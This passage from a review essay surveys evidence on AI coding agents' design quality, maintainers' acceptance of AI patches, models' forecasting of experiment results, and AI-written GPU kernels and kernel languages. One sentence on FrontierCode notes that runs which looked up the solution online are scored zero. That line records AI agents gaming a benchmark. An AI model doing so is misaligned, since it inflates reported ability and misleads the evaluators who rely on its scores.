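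Claude Opus 4.7's work on one eight-stage problem shows how this happens. The program's main function, which reads a command and passes it to the code that handles it, grew from 38 lines to 240, and its CC rose from 13 to 92. At the first stage, the program used a standard library to read the command's options. By the last, Opus had replaced the library with a handwritten loop that handles seven options separately, each in two nearly identical branches. One short helper function would have removed the repetition, but no single stage required one.

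The comparison with human code is rough. The wasteful patterns were drawn partly from faults already noticed in agents' code, which biases the verbosity score against agents, and a new benchmark program is not much like an established project. A more serious weakness is that erosion hardly predicted whether an agent would pass the next stage, with a correlation of −0.02, compared with −0.21 for program length. Erosion predicted the next stage's cost a little better, at 0.17, but length did so at 0.50. The agents' code became messier and they failed more often, but the data do not show that the mess caused the failures. Neither score counts how many modules a change touches, which was Parnas's measure, and eight stages may be too few for the full effect of messy code to appear.

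Each stage also starts without the conversation from the previous one, so the agent has the code but not the reasons behind it. In Naur's terms, the agent is like a programmer taking over someone else's program, even though it wrote the code itself. Some of the decay may therefore come from missing memory, and passing notes between stages might fix that.

### What maintainers would accept

Another way to judge a design is to ask the people who would have to maintain it. The maintainers of an open-source project decide which proposed changes, or pull requests (PRs), to merge into the code. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from such projects, and it counts a solution as correct if it passes the project's tests. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation group METR, four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed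 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR scaled the other acceptance rates to this baseline, so 34% counts as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. They rejected some for style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the original problem, and the tests missed this, so the rejection rate reflects weak tests as well as weak design.

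METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what models can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after the first review. The newest models in the study, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. The human patches changed only about 17 lines on average, so the tasks involved few architectural choices.

FrontierCode, Cognition's benchmark, turns the maintainers' judgment into a score. For the first version, Lu and colleagues worked with more than 20 maintainers, who spent over 40 hours on each task. Ordinary tests check the program's behaviour. The graders also run the agent's own tests on the old, faulty code, where they must fail, because a test that passes there has not detected the fault. Other checks limit how much of the project the agent may change, and a language model compares the code with the maintainer's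 written criteria for design and readability. Some of these criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would insist on them. A patch that misses even one blocker, as Opus 4.8's LOG_WARNING patch did, scores zero. Any other patch receives the weighted share of the criteria it meets. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an updated version also gives zero to runs that made unfair use of the internet, such as looking up the solution.

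The tasks in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, are larger, and the criteria give more weight to thoroughness. For example, the instructions might describe a bug in one part of the code that also exists in a neighbouring part, and the agent should find and fix both. This comes close to testing for cross-cutting consequences, but only those already visible in the existing code. Eight models that had scored between 44% and 55% on version 1.1 scored between 18% and 46% on version 2.0, with Claude Opus 5.5 scoring highest. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison.

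The 49.1% figure is not the share of Fable's patches that maintainers would merge, since a patch can clear every blocker and still lose points. A score of 100% is not the human level either. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, partly because Cognition's audits kept finding cases that the original had overlooked. Some human contributions that maintainers were happy to merge would probably fail a blocker. The maintainers who wrote the criteria were also predicting which habits will cause trouble later. Unlike SlopCodeBench, FrontierCode doesn't go on to make later changes, so it doesn't test those predictions.

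Many of Anthropic's staff see its models' code more favourably. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. The company reports no full consensus on whether Claude's code meets the second requirement as well as human code does, but many staff believe it was worse than human code at Anthropic in late 2025 and had since become roughly equal. The company expected Claude's code to be better than human code within the year.

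This statement and the benchmark results can both be true. Engineers at Anthropic direct Claude's work and review it before merging, so the code they judge has already had the feedback that METR's agents lacked. They also compare it with their colleagues' everyday code, while FrontierCode uses criteria that experts spent a week's work refining for each task. But the statement reports opinions from a company that sells the model, and it came early. Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits until February 2025 and above 80% by May 2026, so nearly all of Claude's code there was less than a year and a half old. The problems Parnas described may not have had time to appear. Anthropic does report that the volume of code has made human review a bottleneck.

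### Ability, instructions or incentives

An agent may design badly because it can't do better, because nobody asked it for good design, or because its training never rewarded good design. The standard prompt in SlopCodeBench instructs the agent to satisfy the specification completely and includes the sentence "That is all you need to do," so an agent can neglect the structure of its code and still be following the prompt.

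Orlanski and colleagues therefore tried two other prompts on three OpenAI models. One lists kinds of verbose and over-engineered code to avoid, and the other requires a written plan before any code.

| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Stages with all tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Standard | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% |
| | Faults to avoid | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% |
| | Plan first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2% |
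| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% |
| | Faults to avoid | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% |
| | Plan first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| | Faults to avoid | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |
| | Plan first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% |

With the list of faults, GPT-5.5's code had less erosion than the human projects' average of 0.34, and its verbosity was close to their average of 0.19. So a large part of the gap between agents and people on these two scores came from the instructions, since the model could already write tidier code.

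However, tidier code did not make the programs easier to extend. GPT-5.5 passed all the tests at 18 stages instead of 29. This comparison may exaggerate the loss, because the standard figures come from each model's best run, but there is no sign of a gain. Quality also kept declining from stage to stage at about the same rate, except in GPT-5.4 with the list of faults. Such a list can help an agent recognize bad code, but it doesn't help the agent guess, as it must at the first stage, that a program for Python will soon have to read C++.

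Developers could make the guess themselves. *Challenges of AI-based software development* (Jackson and Meng, 2026) recommends giving each function of a program its own place in the code, so it's easy to see where a change belongs, and showing the model only the context it needs for its task. This may well work, but it leaves the deep reasoning to people, with the agent filling in the modules.

The evidence on incentives is indirect. A reward for passing tests would be the same for both of Parnas's designs, so training on such rewards would not favor the better one. Stronger models do not always write cleaner code, which suggests that good design does not simply come with general coding ability. Under the standard prompt, erosion rose from 0.70 with Opus 4.5 to 0.76 with Opus 4.7. METR's maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models, whereas in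 SlopCodeBench the later GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 wrote less eroded code than any Claude model tested. These differences look more like the result of training choices than of a general limit, although neither study examined how the companies trained their models.

If incentives are the problem, a developer could train an agent on chains of tasks like these and reward its early decisions according to how little work the later stages take. This would make design partly checkable, but each reward would require running several stages. An experiment that takes less compute could test whether agents lack foresight. Before the first stage, one group of agents would receive a list of likely future changes, like the one Parnas drew up for the index program, and another group would not. If the informed agents later had to rewrite much less code, that would indicate that agents know how to design for a change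 but fail to anticipate it. If they did no better, their weakness would be in forming the abstraction.

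## Predicting what an experiment will show

Forecasting tests an agent's foresight more directly than work on a growing program, which takes many stages and can still leave it unclear whether poor design caused the failures. A model reads about a proposed change to an AI system and predicts its effect, and an experiment shows whether the prediction was right. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of knowing a component of training: describing it, implementing it, and anticipating its effect on a training run. Language models can often do the first two, but only the third takes deep reasoning. Anticipating effects is also useful in practice because, according to *TasteVal* (2026), a researcher who can predict a result accurately can skip the experiment and save the computation for less certain ones.

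### Choosing between two published ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built the first benchmark for predicting which of two AI research ideas works better. They collected papers from leading AI conferences and used a language model to summarise the methods in each, leaving out the results. Each test item gives a research goal and two methods, and the forecaster must say which did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. Both methods come from the same paper because results from different papers may reflect different settings or data. Human checkers corrected or removed faulty items, leaving 1,585 pairs for testing.

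A model whose training data included the paper could reproduce the answer without predicting it. To prevent this, Wen and colleagues required at least one idea in each test pair to date from after 1 June 2024, the end of the training data for their base model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Their system could search for related papers, but only those published before that date. After training on 6,000 older pairs, it chose correctly in 77% of the test pairs. GPT-4.1 without this training scored 51.9% with the same search tool, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 scored about the same or slightly higher.

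Wen and colleagues' scoring rule makes it hard to judge their claim that the untrained models do no better than guessing. They showed each pair of ideas in both orders and counted it as correct only if the model picked the right idea both times. A model that guessed independently each time would score 25%, while one that guessed once and kept its answer would score 50%. A score of 51.9% may therefore reflect some skill if the model often changed its answer when the order changed.

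Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing judged 45 of the harder pairs, with five people on each pair. Their majority votes were right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the trained system. Counting only the researcher who turned out best on each topic, the figure was 60.0%. The system therefore got only seven more pairs right than the majority and two more than the best researchers. Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 pairs from unpublished projects, which no model could have read about. It got 21 right, or 63.6%, but the rough 95% interval of 47% to 80% includes 50%.

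Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, scored 77.1% with a much smaller model trained on pairs of methods from public leaderboards. GPT-5 scored 61.1% without that training. But on recent leaderboards from outside language processing, the best of the trained models scored 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%. That set also included near-ties, so the drop is not purely a failure to generalise. One version of the trained model scored 67.5% on the test set of Wen and colleagues.

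### Forecasting new runs

Other studies from 2026 use experiments that no paper has reported. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses programs that agents wrote for machine-learning competitions. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better of two programs 61.5% of the time. When it ranked a longer list, its first choice was the best program only 31.1% of the time.

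*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two candidate programs would lead to the higher score, counting later improvements built on each. Three leading models were right 64.7% to 67.4% of the time. Accuracy rose to 78.5% when an agent first ran small pilot experiments for five minutes, and to 84.0% when it ran them for four hours. This supports the view that a laboratory can make up for weak predictions by testing, at least where a short test is informative. Pilots that left out the learning-rate schedule to save time, for example, were much less reliable.

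In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the new score itself, because a choice between two options doesn't show whether the forecaster knows how large an effect will be. Three models proposed 288 single changes to programs for eight old competitions, half of them meant to help and half to hurt. Five models then predicted the results, 269 of which were usable. In the table, R² is the share of variation that the predictions and the actual changes have in common, and the slope shows how much the predictions grew as the actual changes grew. A perfect forecaster would score 1 on both.

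| Model | R² | Slope | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

Under a simple statistical model, running the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks highest would capture √0.49, or 70%, of the gain from the best idea, which makes the ranking useful for deciding what to run first. But all five models underestimated large effects, the ones researchers most want to find. Each experiment ran only once, so some of the forecasting error is unpredictable noise in the results.

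One of the misses concerned GPT-6 Astra's proposal to penalize large weights much more strongly in a simple dog-breed classifier. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would fall by 1.29 standard deviations, but it rose by 1.00. The classifier was only the starting point for a neural network that the program trained afterwards, so the result depended on how the change to the classifier affected the network.

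Language models can predict experimental results much better when they have records of past experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) draws on 2,653 experiments on nine AI systems, which took about 172,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 GPUs. It reports how well Claude Opus 5 could rank untried changes, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for an unrelated one. On the five systems in this test, giving the model records of earlier experiments on the same system raised the average correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. On one of the five, raising reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, whereas adding records at low effort increased it to 0.89. In that setting, a lack of past results limited the model's forecasts more than a lack of reasoning did.

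Zhao and colleagues gave models the first fifth of a training run, along with its settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. In one experiment, the code for half of the runs froze the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) after the visible part ended. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 picked the better run in all 36 pairs, while picking whichever run was ahead at the end of the visible part was right 46% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol also came close on the size of the effect, predicting that freezing would raise the training loss by 0.098 when the measured increase was 0.116. However, all 36 pairs involve the same change, so they repeatedly test whether the models know what freezing the embeddings does.

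The same models were much worse at predicting which runs would fail. With one false alarm allowed for every five healthy runs, language models that saw the full context caught 36% of failing runs in advance, and a simple statistical method caught 41%. Zhao and colleagues note that failures are among the outcomes researchers write up least often.

### Anthropic's next-step test

A researcher who chooses what to try next is implicitly predicting what the attempt will show. Anthropic tested such choices in a June 2026 report. It examined sessions from January to March in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In 129 of these sessions, it identified a point where the researcher took a detour that led the work astray for a while. Various Claude models were given only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate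 Claude, which had been shown how the session ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model of November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview, from April 2026, won 64%.

These figures do not show that Mythos Preview chooses better than researchers in general, because Anthropic selected moments at which the researcher had made a weak choice. Even a model with worse judgment overall could often make a better choice at those moments. Anthropic says this is not a like-for-like comparison. It also ran the test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

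The two results allow a rough calculation. Suppose that a share *q* of all research decisions are detours, that the rest are strong moves, and that the 20% applies to Mythos Preview. Its overall rate of wins would be

0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*)

This exceeds one half only if *q* is above about 0.68, so more than two-thirds of the researchers' decisions would have to be detours. Real decisions don't divide so neatly, and some of the remaining 80% may have been ties. Still, the calculation shows how much the headline figure depends on the selection.

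Sampling error adds uncertainty. A score of 64% on 129 cases has a standard error of √(0.64 × 0.36/129), or 4.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly 56% to 72%. If the two models' results were independent, the interval for their 13-point difference would be about 1 to 25 points. Improvement is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain.

The Claude judge may favour suggestions that resemble its own, although the 20% result rules out a judge that nearly always picks Claude's. The judge was also given the outcome of the researcher's step, whereas nobody had carried out the model's step. It was therefore comparing an untested proposal with a known disappointment in the first set and with a known success in the second. This would favour the model in the first set and the researcher in the second, so it could explain some of the gap between 64% and 20%. A stronger test would be to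 carry out both steps from the same point and have researchers assess the results without knowing who had proposed which. The trend across models is more reliable than the percentages themselves, since every model was tested on the same moments, but newer models may also write more persuasive proposals.

### Three explanations of a correct forecast

One success in the study by Bansal and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell why a forecast was right. The task, from an old competition, was to predict whether people who asked for a free pizza on the website Reddit received one. Fable 5.1 proposed adding a column that shows whether the giver's username is known. Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 2.96 standard deviations, and the actual figure was 2.75. Opus 5.5 may have used a causal model to work out that the column gives away the answer, since only a successful request has a giver. But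 it may also have read about this column, given the competition's age. A surface cue could at least have suggested the direction, because proposals to add information usually sound like improvements.

Testing a model on unpublished ideas, or on papers that came out after its training data ends, can rule out memory of the exact result but not familiarity with similar work. When Wen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, whose knowledge ended in 2021, the same training as GPT-4.1, its score rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%. They suspect that GPT-4.1 did better partly because it knew more recent research, though it is also a stronger model.

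A better check on familiarity is to compare the model with a method that uses only similarity. Wang and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour rule, which predicts that a change will do what the most similar past changes did. The rule worked fairly well within one system. When the records came from other systems, its average correlation was 0.36, against 0.73 for Claude with the same records. In one case, the proposed change was a variant of Muon, an algorithm for updating a model's parameters. The rule predicted a gain of 0.018 on the benchmark's scale because similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere. But the target system already used Muon, and the variant made it worse by 0.036. Claude had predicted a loss of 0.035 without any records, although noticing that a system already has a component is only a small step towards understanding it.

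Researchers can test whether a system relies on surface cues by changing how the ideas are described but not the ideas themselves. Wen and colleagues added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, which hardly affected their system. They also had a language model suggest hundreds of possible cues, such as more specialised methods, and kept 289 that could be tested. On average, the system was 81.3% accurate when the cue pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it pointed to the loser. The system therefore did not rely on any one of these cues alone, but they may explain some of its accuracy.

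Zheng and colleagues varied the context instead. With only the task description and the code, DeepSeek-V3.2 chose correctly 56.7% of the time. Adding a written analysis of the right data raised this to 61.3%, while adding irrelevant context gave 56.8%. So nearly five points depended on how well the program suited its data. The rest of the advantage over guessing could come from general knowledge of which methods tend to perform best, or from cues in the code.

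Asking the model for its reasons is less reliable. The forecasting prompt in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) asks the model to distinguish analogy with past experiments from extrapolation based on a mechanism, but the reasons it states may not be what produced its answer. One model that Mule and colleagues trained justified some choices by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

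The most informative experiment would ask a forecaster to predict the effect of the same change, described in the same words, in two systems where it has opposite effects. A forecaster that relied on the wording or on how the change usually performs would give the same answer for both systems, while one with a causal model would predict opposite effects. Researchers could also test pairs of changes that help separately but hurt together, which Bansal and colleagues did not do.

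A model that passed a forecasting test would still only have predicted results that someone else chose to ask about, usually a single score. For MiniMax's hybrid attention, it could have predicted the standard test scores correctly and still missed the weakness in multi-hop reasoning. In a test closer to deep reasoning, the model would get only a description of the change and have to identify which parts of the system to check.

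## Designing a programming abstraction for GPUs

P1's example of deep reasoning was designing an abstraction for GPU code that covers most of deep learning and still suits the hardware. This is hard because a GPU is fast only when a program moves data through its memory in the right way. Programmers can't control this if the abstraction hides the memory completely, but if it hides nothing, every program takes research-level effort to write. People have designed several languages that compromise between the two. Language models now write very fast code in them, and in 2026 they began to help design new ones.

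### Memory, matrix units and tiles

Nvidia's H100 has 132 cores, each of which runs many threads in groups of 32 called warps. Its tensor cores, which multiply small matrices, can do 16 times as much arithmetic as its general-purpose units (Spector, Arora and colleagues, 2024, *ThunderKittens*). A fast kernel therefore has to keep the tensor cores supplied with numbers, which start out in the GPU's large but slow main memory. On the chip, all the cores use a smaller and faster L2 cache, and each core has its own shared memory, which is smaller and faster still.

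To multiply large matrices, a kernel cuts them into tiles, which are blocks small enough to fit on the chip. Multiplying two *T* × *T* tiles takes *T*³ multiplications and about as many additions, or 2*T*³ operations. With 16-bit numbers, each tile takes up 2*T*² bytes, so the kernel loads 4*T*² bytes. It therefore does

2*T*³ / 4*T*² = *T*/2 operations per byte

An H100's tensor cores can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, while its main memory supplies about 3.35 trillion bytes a second. To keep the tensor cores busy, a kernel has to do about 295 operations for every byte it loads. A kernel that loaded 16 × 16 tiles straight from main memory would do only 8, leaving the tensor cores idle about 97% of the time. To reach 295 this way, the tiles would have to be 590 numbers wide, and two tiles of that size would need about six times as much space as a core's shared memory has.

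The same calculation for the faster memories shows why reusing data on the chip helps. The sizes and speeds come from Spector and colleagues, except for the exact speed of main memory.

| Memory | Size | Speed | Operations needed per byte | Tile width needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 295 | 590 |
| L2 cache | 50 MB | 12 TB/s | 82 | 165 |
| Shared memory | 227 KB per core | 33 TB/s | 30 | 60 |

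A kernel multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices would perform 2,048 operations per byte if it loaded each number from main memory only once. A good kernel gets partway there by keeping tiles in shared memory while the tensor cores reuse them, and by giving neighbouring cores work that uses the same rows or columns, so that data one core has fetched is already in the L2 cache when the next core needs it.

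Tile size also affects other parts of the kernel. Larger tiles allow more reuse, but they leave less room for the next tile, which some warps should be loading while others compute on the current one. Tile size also determines how many blocks of work there are. With 133 blocks for 132 cores, the last block runs alone in a second round, and the kernel takes about twice as long as it would with 132. The arrangement of a tile in shared memory affects speed too, because shared memory has 32 banks and threads that need different data from the same bank have to take turns. Even in a small program, one choice can affect several parts, and the designer of an abstraction has to decide which of these effects programmers should see.

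### FlashAttention, Triton and ThunderKittens

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, computes full attention exactly but moves much less data than a naive kernel. A naive kernel writes the score of every query against every key to main memory, then reads the scores back to turn them into weights. For a text of 8,192 tokens, one head's scores take up 128 MiB in 16-bit numbers, while its queries, keys and values, at 128 dimensions each, total only 6 MiB. FlashAttention goes through the keys and values tile by tile and never stores the full table of scores.

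The obstacle is that the weights must add up to 1, and their total isn't known until the last tile. As *AVO* (2026) explains, FlashAttention gets around this by keeping running totals. *Programming AMD XDNA NPUs with Open-source Compiler Tools* (2026) sets out the steps. For each query, the kernel stores the highest score so far, *u*, a running sum, *s*, and a running output, *o*. When a tile brings new scores *x*(*i*) with values *v*(*i*), the kernel computes

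*u*′ = the larger of *u* and the highest *x*(*i*)

*s*′ = *s* · exp(*u* − *u*′) + Σ exp(*x*(*i*) − *u*′)

*o*′ = *o* · exp(*u* − *u*′) + Σ exp(*x*(*i*) − *u*′) · *v*(*i*)

After the last tile, the result is *o*/*s*. Suppose two tokens in different tiles have scores of 1 and 3 and values of 10 and 20. After the first tile, *s* is 1 and *o* is 10. The second tile raises the highest score to 3, so the kernel multiplies both totals by exp(−2), about 0.135, before adding the new terms. Then *s* is 1.135 and *o* is 21.35, so the result is 18.8, the same as computing both weights at once would give.

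FlashAttention's users call a single function and don't need to know about tiles. But a different kind of attention often requires a new kernel, and so does a new chip. According to Spector and colleagues, FlashAttention-2 lost 47% of its performance when moved to the H100, and FlashAttention-3 came out more than two years after the chip did.

Triton, a programming language from 2019 that OpenAI now develops, is much more general. A CUDA programmer writes what each thread does, whereas a Triton programmer writes what happens to a whole tile, and the compiler divides the work among threads, decides what goes in shared memory and adds the synchronisation. A programmer can write FlashAttention in Triton as a loop over tiles containing the three updates above, which is far less work than writing it in CUDA. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*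 (2026) points out that the programmer still has to write a full kernel and think about memory access. Relying on the compiler can also limit experts, who may want to give different warps different jobs or use an instruction that the compiler doesn't support yet.

ThunderKittens, from Stanford, began as a test of whether a few small abstractions could cover most AI kernels. Its basic data type is a 16 × 16 tile, which suits the tensor cores. Programmers combine these into larger tiles and keep them on the chip, so the small tile size doesn't cause the data shortage calculated above. The library picks one of three layouts for each tile in shared memory. Layouts are easy to get wrong by hand, and Spector and colleagues found threads waiting for the same memory bank even in FlashAttention-3. The programmer fills in a template's four functions, for loading, computing, storing and finishing, and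 the template coordinates the warps that run them.

ThunderKittens matched Nvidia's library on matrix multiplication and FlashAttention-3 on the attention computation used when running a model. It beat the strongest existing kernels by 10% to 40% on attention's backward pass, which is used in training, and was up to 14 times as fast on linear attention. The small team that wrote these kernels included undergraduates who had never used CUDA, which is good evidence that the abstraction works for people other than its designers.

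| Abstraction | Hides | Exposes | Makes awkward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | Tiles, memory traffic and the table of scores | One function that computes attention | New kinds of attention, new chips |
| Triton | Threads, shared memory, synchronisation | Tile sizes, reads and writes to main memory | Different jobs for different warps, unsupported instructions |
| ThunderKittens | Memory layouts, most of the synchronisation | Tiles at each level of memory, with all of C++ underneath | Irregular work that fits neither the tiles nor the template |

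FlashAttention is designed around the hardware but covers only one operation, while Triton covers many but gives programmers less control. ThunderKittens comes closer to what P1 wanted, though its users have to know more about the chip. Designers also have to revisit the abstraction with each generation of chips. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, for example, have a separate memory for the tensor cores that the H100 lacks, and a kernel language has to support it.

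### How fast AI-written kernels are

A model that writes a kernel in CUDA or Triton is optimising inside an abstraction that someone else designed. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) created *KernelBench* to test this kind of optimisation. It has 250 tasks written in PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, and the model has to write code that gives the same results faster. *AutoSci* (2026) quotes the scores from the benchmark's launch in February 2025, when the best reasoning models matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of the tasks. Even then, ten rounds of revision with feedback raised the share of DeepSeek-R1's kernels that were correct and faster than PyTorch from 36% to 72% on chains of several operations.

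Some early reported speed-ups were invalid because the scoring was flawed. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used corrected scoring in *KernelBench-Verified* and found that the best of seven models, GPT-5.5, wrote kernels that ran on average at 0.88 times PyTorch's speed. The models had five attempts at each task but could not run or revise their code, so the result is weak evidence of how well agents, which can do both, would perform.

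Agents do much better. *D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 26 kernel tasks on Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, with up to 350 turns per task. Each agent attempted every task twice, once with a written explanation of an expert's design and once without it, and never saw the expert's code. In a separate run, each model proposed a design in words, which another language model graded. The speeds below are multiples of the speed of Claude Fable 5's first correct kernel.

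| Writer | Grade for proposed design (of 100) | Speed without the expert's design | Speed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73 | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67 | 1.38 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72 | 1.31 | 2.01 |
| GLM-5.3 | 59 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 63 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| Human experts | – | 2.33 | – |

Working without any guidance, GPT-6 Astra wrote kernels that were 15% faster than the experts'. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because they knew which input sizes the test would use and could tune for them, while the expert kernels came from general-purpose libraries. But the agents also had to write in Triton, which has the limits described above.

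The explanations covered the algorithm, the movement of data and low-level tricks. One task was the Muon training algorithm, which updates a 4,096 × 11,008 matrix five times in a row. The expert realized that a kernel can combine several of these updates using only 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, and access the large one much less often. Most of Astra's benefit from guidance came from such algorithmic ideas, so even the best model in the test was missing some of them. Ideas were not the whole difference between models, since GPT-5.6 Sol's proposed designs earned almost the same grade as Astra's, but its unguided kernels were only half as fast. The grades compare proposals with the expert's design, so they may not reflect ideas that go beyond it.

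*CompoundingKernel* (Dumoulin, 2026) reports correct kernels for all 235 problems in another benchmark, SOL-ExecBench. On the 209 problems with public leaderboards, the kernels were 4.4 times as fast as the reference code, and on 11 November they ranked first on three of those leaderboards. The agents that wrote them started from each problem's PyTorch definition, without example kernels. More than a thousand agents ran at once, and a shared archive kept every correct kernel so that later agents could improve on it. Dumoulin found that the rate of reliable measurements limited the search more than the number of agents did. That fits a method that relies on trying many designs rather than predicting which will be fastest.

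Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, searches in a similar way but produced something more reusable. It evolved a rule for choosing tile sizes in a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it used only measured running times, with no description of the hardware, and its rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule human experts had designed. Other people's programs can benefit from such a rule without being modified. But the idea of dividing the work into tiles already existed, and AlphaEvolve only improved the choice of sizes.

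Agents can also learn about a chip that their training data barely covers. P1 told Owen that writing fast CUDA code involved reverse-engineering the hardware, knowledge that few people write down. In *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop*, Chun (2026) describes agents that did something similar for a FuriosaAI accelerator, which has its own sparsely documented language. They ran small programs to measure the chip, recorded which instructions the compiler would accept, and rechecked their notes when the tools changed. After 12 days, their three kernels were on average 9.3 times as fast as the official ones. Each took at most 1.25 times as long as the chip needs just to move the model's weights, so there was little room to make them faster.

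Anthropic runs a broader test on every model it releases. Claude receives a training program for a small AI model and has to cut its running time as far as it can, and the faster version must still pass the original tests for correctness. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. Since successive speedups multiply, 52x is nearly three fourfold improvements in a row, which would give 64x.

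Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and that nobody should expect a real training run to speed up by as much. The comparison between models is sounder because they all started from the same code. The comparison with people is less complete because it doesn't show how far a skilled person would get in a week. The test also differs from designing an abstraction because its goal and measure of success are set in advance.

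### Languages and libraries that AI helped design

A timer can show within seconds whether a kernel is fast, but an abstraction has to serve programs nobody has written yet, so its designer faces the problem Parnas described for modules. AI systems have a much shorter record of designing abstractions than of writing fast kernels, and people took part in all the main cases.

*VibeTensor* (Xu, Chen and colleagues at Nvidia, January 2026) describes a deep-learning library that AI agents wrote over about two months. People set the goals but did not review individual changes. The core has more than 63,000 lines, and the library can train small models correctly. Some of the accompanying kernels were faster than PyTorch's, including an attention kernel that was 1.54 times as fast in one setting. But training with the library took 1.7 to 6.2 times as long as with PyTorch.

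Xu and colleagues attribute part of this to a "Frankenstein" effect, in which individually reasonable parts make a poor whole. For example, the library allows only one backward pass at a time across the program. This rule is simple and prevents some errors, but it can make independent work queue and leave fast kernels idle. The agents that built the library failed to foresee these effects across the system. The library is weaker evidence about inventing abstractions, because its interface largely copies PyTorch's. The agents also dated from late 2025 and early 2026, and the prototype was not meant to compete on speed.

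*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* describes µCUTLASS, a new, compact language for agents to use when configuring kernels from CUTLASS, a large Nvidia library that already contains much of the expertise needed. People set the design principles, including the language's main purpose and limits, and then developed the grammar and compiler together with an AI system.

Agents contributed more to the language in *CAKE* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from Nvidia and Carnegie Mellon University. The project began with a collection of fast kernels from existing libraries and no fixed vocabulary. Agents looked for recurring patterns in these kernels, such as one group of warps loading data while another does the arithmetic, and turned them into candidate constructs for the language. They then rewrote existing kernels in it. When a kernel needed something the language could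 not express, they proposed an extension and tested it against the kernels they had already rewritten.

In the resulting language, a programmer names the groups of warps, assigns each a job, declares the memory it will use and marks where one group must wait for another. The compiler works out the addresses and other bookkeeping. The language exposes the decisions that Triton hides, and the compiler can check them before the program runs. If two groups of warps would use the same memory in the wrong order, the agent gets an error message that points to the fault instead of a program that hangs.

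To test whether the language helps, Ye and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write a kernel for k-means, a method of sorting data points into clusters. It wrote three versions in CAKE and three directly in CUDA and Nvidia's lower-level instruction language, with the same budget and without access to existing low-level code. The median CAKE version ran at 1.144 times the speed of a tuned Triton kernel, and the median version without CAKE ran at 0.928 times. The evidence is limited to six runs on one task, and the best version without CAKE, at 1.151 times, was faster than the median CAKE version. The test also doesn't separate the effect of the language from that of its error messages and performance estimates.

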